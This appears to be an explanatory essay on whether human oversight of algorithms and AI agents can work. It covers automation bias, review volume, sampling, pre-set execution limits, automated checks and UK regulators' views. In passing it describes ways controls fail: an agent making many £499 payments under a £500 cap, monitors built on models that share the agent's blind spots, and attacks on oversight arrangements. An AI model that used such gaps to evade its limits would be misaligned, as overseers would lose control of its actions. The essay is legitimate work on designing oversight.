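The evidence for the claim about people's abilities was mostly older research on automation, including a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. In this research, people accepted wrong advice, rejected right advice and misjudged an algorithm's accuracy. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a reply to Green, gives examples from outside the laboratory. Police in the UK assumed that a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was. Judges in the United States commonly overruled algorithmic recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. A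 later study found that if judges had followed the recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe.

Organisations also tend to introduce an algorithm when it outperforms people and then ask people to correct it, which is the irony Bainbridge described. Suppose the CT tool misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist working alone would misread 80, including ten that the tool also misreads. The radiologist would correctly read 40 of the 50 scans that the tool gets wrong, so even a less accurate person could help. But the radiologist would also misread 70 scans that the tool gets right. Overruling the tool at every disagreement would fix 40 errors and add 70, so the radiologist has to know which disagreements to act on.

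Later findings support the claim that people often fail. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command, and technology workers who were trying hard accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong answers. But other results show that performance depends on conditions. Programmers repaired more silent defects after seeing their first results, and pairs of inspectors found more targets than people working alone. Walter also cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people in a real workplace overruled many of an algorithm's wrong recommendations.

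So the evidence fits the claim that people often fail to oversee algorithms under the conditions employers give them, but not the stronger claim that they cannot oversee them under any conditions. The weaker claim is enough for Green's argument, because the policies apply to ordinary workplaces.

The claim about what policymakers assume is more out of date. The EDPS now publishes a list of mistaken assumptions about oversight, and Colorado makes employers prove that a reviewer was free to reject a score. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias but doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

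The conclusion that overseers make flawed systems look acceptable depends on how other people react to the overseers. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites an experiment by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they learned that a human was in the loop. This shows that an overseer can reassure people, but not that agencies adopt more flawed systems as a result.

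The size of that effect determines whether a weak overseer is better than none. Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm that gets 50 in 1,000 decisions wrong, and overseers correct 30% of the errors, leaving 35. If the office would have used the algorithm for the same 1,000 decisions without overseers, they help. If their presence persuades the office to use it for 1,500 decisions, about 52 errors get through, compared with 50 without them. The break-even point is about 1,430 decisions. A full comparison would also count the mistakes caseworkers would have made in the extra cases.

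The argument's claim about blame is the hardest to dismiss, because an organisation can blame an overseer whether or not that person had a real chance of preventing the harm, as Elish's work on moral crumple zones shows.

### When nobody can keep up

Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). An employer could relieve that pressure by hiring more reviewers. AI agents are harder to oversee because they can take more actions, and take them faster, than people can review. Training and authority don't solve this problem, since even an expert with full power to stop an agent needs time to read what it is doing.

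*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each action, the agent no longer saves much time, but if the leader only looks at overall patterns now and then, the agent may already have sent a journalist something confidential.

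Volume and speed are separate obstacles to human review. Suppose a bank runs 200 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and a proper review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing each hour's 12,000 actions would take 100 people working without a break. The bank could hire them, but it would probably lose the savings that led it to use agents. If a trading agent can do serious damage in two seconds, however, even 1,000 reviewers would be too late unless the agent had to wait for their approval.

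Some actions, such as deleting a database or making a large payment, can wait while a person spends ten minutes on the decision. The argument therefore shows that people can't review every action in real time, but it doesn't rule out reviewing a few important ones.

It also doesn't rule out oversight by an organisation over weeks. At 12,000 actions an hour, the bank's agents take about two million actions a week. One person could review a random sample of 1,000 in a little over eight hours. If the share of faulty actions rose from 1% to 2%, a reviewer who recognised every fault would find 20 in the sample on average, up from 10. If the share stayed at 1%, chance would produce 20 or more in fewer than one week in 100. A sample of 1,000 would work almost as well for 20 million actions, because its precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

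Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, the agents take about 20 such actions a week, but the sample has only a 1% chance of including one. Sampling also finds faults only after they have happened. The bank can use the results to correct its agents and prevent future harm, but it needs some other protection against a single disastrous action.

### Giving overseers better conditions

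Sterz et al. and Gaube et al. treat an overseer's capacity as depending on things an organisation can change, such as working time, training, displays and permission to act. On this view, when overseers fail under poor conditions, that is a reason to improve the conditions.

Walter describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on their past decisions helped them both to recognise bias and to decide better. Walter considers feedback most promising where the algorithm, the task, the data and the person stay the same, which excludes many AI systems because they are updated often.

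Walter also wants the law to require a test of oversight for every high-risk use and to stop organisations from relying on oversight that fails. Green would also accept human oversight where evidence supports it, so the two are closer than Walter implies by presenting this proposal as an alternative to Green and claiming that Green suggests abandoning oversight altogether.

Giving reviewers good conditions takes time, which is often what the organisation hoped to save. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to decide a claim alone and nine to check an algorithm's decision properly, the algorithm saves one minute. A busy office will be tempted to cut the checking to two minutes and still call it oversight. Even if the office resists this, its caseworkers may lose skills by relying on the algorithm. Better conditions also don't help when an AI agent acts within two seconds, because the reviewer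 has no time to intervene.

### Moving oversight to institutions

Green proposes making institutions, not individual overseers, the main safeguard for government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. The agency would therefore have to prove its case before the algorithm could harm anyone.

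Laux also assumes that overseers will make mistakes or have bad incentives. Democracies limit officials with elections, courts and divided powers rather than relying on them to be wise and honest, and these limits can give citizens good reason to trust the system. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and uses it to derive six principles for overseeing AI.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it can go wrong |
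|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers can do their job | People may agree on how to count injuries but not on what is fair |
| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors, so they don't depend on one client | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, in case one has bad motives | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
| Limited powers | Oversight bodies check one another | Power may move to a less competent body |
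| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal, and negligent overseers may be liable | People can't challenge oversight they know nothing about |
| Transparency | Publishing how oversight works and how well it performs | Lay people may not understand what an agency publishes |

The principles can conflict. For example, rotation can remove an auditor who has just learned how a system works. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

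Laux also uses the principle of collective decisions to criticise the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches. If the rule is meant to improve judgment, it should require a third person. Three people who are each right 70% of the time, and judge independently, reach a correct majority 78% of the time, whereas two people who disagree have no majority. Two people are enough if the rule is only meant to block false matches.

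The people in an institution can share the biases of the overseers it replaces. A public review may approve a system because the system harms only an unpopular minority. This is an obvious risk in immigration enforcement, because many of the people affected cannot vote. Approval can also go out of date, since a software update may change the algorithm a month after the vote.

The proposals also suit governments better than companies, because a city council can refuse an algorithm on the public's behalf, while a bank's customers have no equivalent vote. Laux thinks the six principles may still be relevant to companies, citing Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. However, an institution that hears appeals can only correct such mistakes after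 they happen.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

People can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it specifies rules, values and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person reviews its logs and revises these limits. The research leader might let the agent decline routine invitations, forbid it to mention unpublished results, and require it to pass on every message from a journalist.

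This moves most of the human work to before and after the agent acts, when speed matters less. Baum and colleagues take the idea from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring becomes harder as automation increases, so supervisors have to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

Software can enforce some limits without anyone watching. A bank could let an agent propose any payment but have separate software refuse those above £500. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that members discussed such controls, which they called "execution boundaries". The Bank runs the consortium with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*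 (2025) suggests using financial infrastructure more broadly as chokepoints for controlling agents.

It is hard to write limits that cover what people care about. An agent that can't make a payment above £500 can still make 100 payments of £499. The bank could add a limit on the daily total, but it would have to think of that beforehand. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can rely on an employee's training and experience, and can talk to the employee to check that they understand why something matters. An AI agent may not have learned the unwritten rules, and a conversation may not correct its behaviour, so people have to make more of those rules explicit.

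They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the correspondence example, the leader might forget to mention confidentiality, the instructions might express it badly, the agent might break a clear rule, or the leader might overlook the breach in the logs. People still miss faults during inspection, though the leader now has more time to look.

Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the limits must answer for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Answering for an action means explaining and justifying it, which is less than accepting blame. This is reasonable to ask of someone who chose to use the agent and could shape its limits. But if an employer hands a junior employee an agent with fixed settings and asks for a signature, the employee only appears to be in control.

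### Letting software check the routine cases

Software can check every action and send people only those that look risky, which is the most direct answer to the volume problem. Laux notes that companies already moderate content this way because people can't read everything users post.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An automated check flags 90 of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 833 hours to review all the actions, but about nine to review the flagged ones.

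| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions for people to review | 100,000 | 1,089 |
| Harmful share of those actions | 0.1% | 8% |
| Harmful actions that people never see | 0 | 10 |

The smaller workload leaves people time for consequential decisions. They should also find it easier to stay alert, because one action in 12 is now harmful instead of one in 1,000.

Adding a person can still weaken the check. If people recognise only 60% of the flagged harmful actions and allow the rest, they stop 54 of the 100 harmful actions. Automatically blocking everything flagged would stop 90, but it would also stop 999 harmless actions, so the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The bank could block the most dangerous kinds of action automatically and let people decide on the others.

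The automated check also needs oversight. If another program oversees it, that program needs oversight too, so people have to take over at some point. But testing a check is easier than supervising an agent in real time. Testers can run 10,000 known harmful actions through the check overnight, since it doesn't tire and nobody's job is at risk. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, blocked far more of the planted commands than its human testers did.

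A check that does well in tests may still miss new kinds of harm. If the check runs on a model similar to the agent's, the check and the agent may both miss the same fault. Gaube and colleagues add that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves. And if people see only what the check flags, they can't learn from the ten harmful actions it missed. The organisation should also have people review a random sample of the actions the check let through.

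People must also decide what counts as consequential, which is a value judgment. A bank may treat a £200 payment as routine even though it is a customer's monthly food budget. Laux argues that organisations should disclose when their oversight relies on AI and what methods and data it uses. This would let outsiders challenge such choices.

### Why financial regulators doubt the human in the loop

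Financial regulators began to express some of these doubts publicly in 2026. In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) went further on agents, saying that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do "is unlikely to be realistic" and that new governance and accountability frameworks may be necessary. Seers (2026) reported this as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. As recently as 1 April, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* had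 pointed to its 2023 principles for managing model risk, which apply whatever the technology.

Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members worried that a kill switch could stop payments across the financial system along with the faulty AI. They also thought agents might act too fast for existing ways of escalating problems. In June, members suggested more wargaming, which means simulating crises to find failures in advance. The minutes record members' opinions and are not a guide to future policy.

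The FCA still supports human oversight. Its chief executive said in 2026 that accountability must remain clear and that firms should design AI with "the right human oversight", according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The FCA doesn't plan rules specific to AI, but the law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms to be able to show how their governance works in practice. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

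Holding someone senior to the human in the loop accountable makes sense if that person can change the system. A senior manager can limit what agents may do, hire more reviewers or cancel a project, none of which a reviewer with a queue of prompts can do. But accountability prevents harm, such as a crash, only if managers expect consequences and have enough information to act beforehand.

It is also unclear what these managers must do to meet their duty. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the FCA's published findings reveal little about what it expects. If nobody defines which precautions are reasonable, the manager may replace the reviewer as the person who takes the blame.

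### What to do when nobody can show that oversight works

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't possible. An organisation that has tested its overseers and found them inadequate can restrict the system's use, redesign the system or accept the risk openly.

Restricting use is the safest choice when mistakes are severe and hard to reverse. A bank could let an agent prepare payments but not send them. A benefits office could let an algorithm approve claims automatically but never refuse them, so that its errors cost the office money rather than leave someone without an income. In some fields, even competent oversight may not make the use acceptable. Gaube and colleagues note that scholars question whether meaningful human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible.

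Redesign is better when the system is useful but gives people too little time or information. Developers can make actions reversible, add a delay before dangerous steps or break a large task into parts that a person can check. They can also reduce the human role. Laux describes how Airbus built flight systems that can override a pilot's input to prevent human error, whereas Boeing let pilots override the automation. If tests show that people's interventions do more harm than good, removing the override may be safer, although Laux thinks this would be harder to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act.

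Restricting or redesigning an AI system has drawbacks too. Suppose a system without effective oversight gets 50 in 1,000 cases wrong, and the people it would replace get 80 wrong. If the errors are equally serious, rejecting the system for lack of oversight would mean 30 more errors per 1,000 cases. An organisation might then reasonably use it and accept the remaining risk.

To accept the risk openly, the organisation would have to publish the expected number and kinds of errors, say who decided to accept them, and give the people affected a way to appeal and receive compensation. It would also have to stop describing its overseers as a safeguard against errors they can't catch. The people who bear the risk should have a say in the decision, because the system's errors rarely harm the organisation that saves money by using it.
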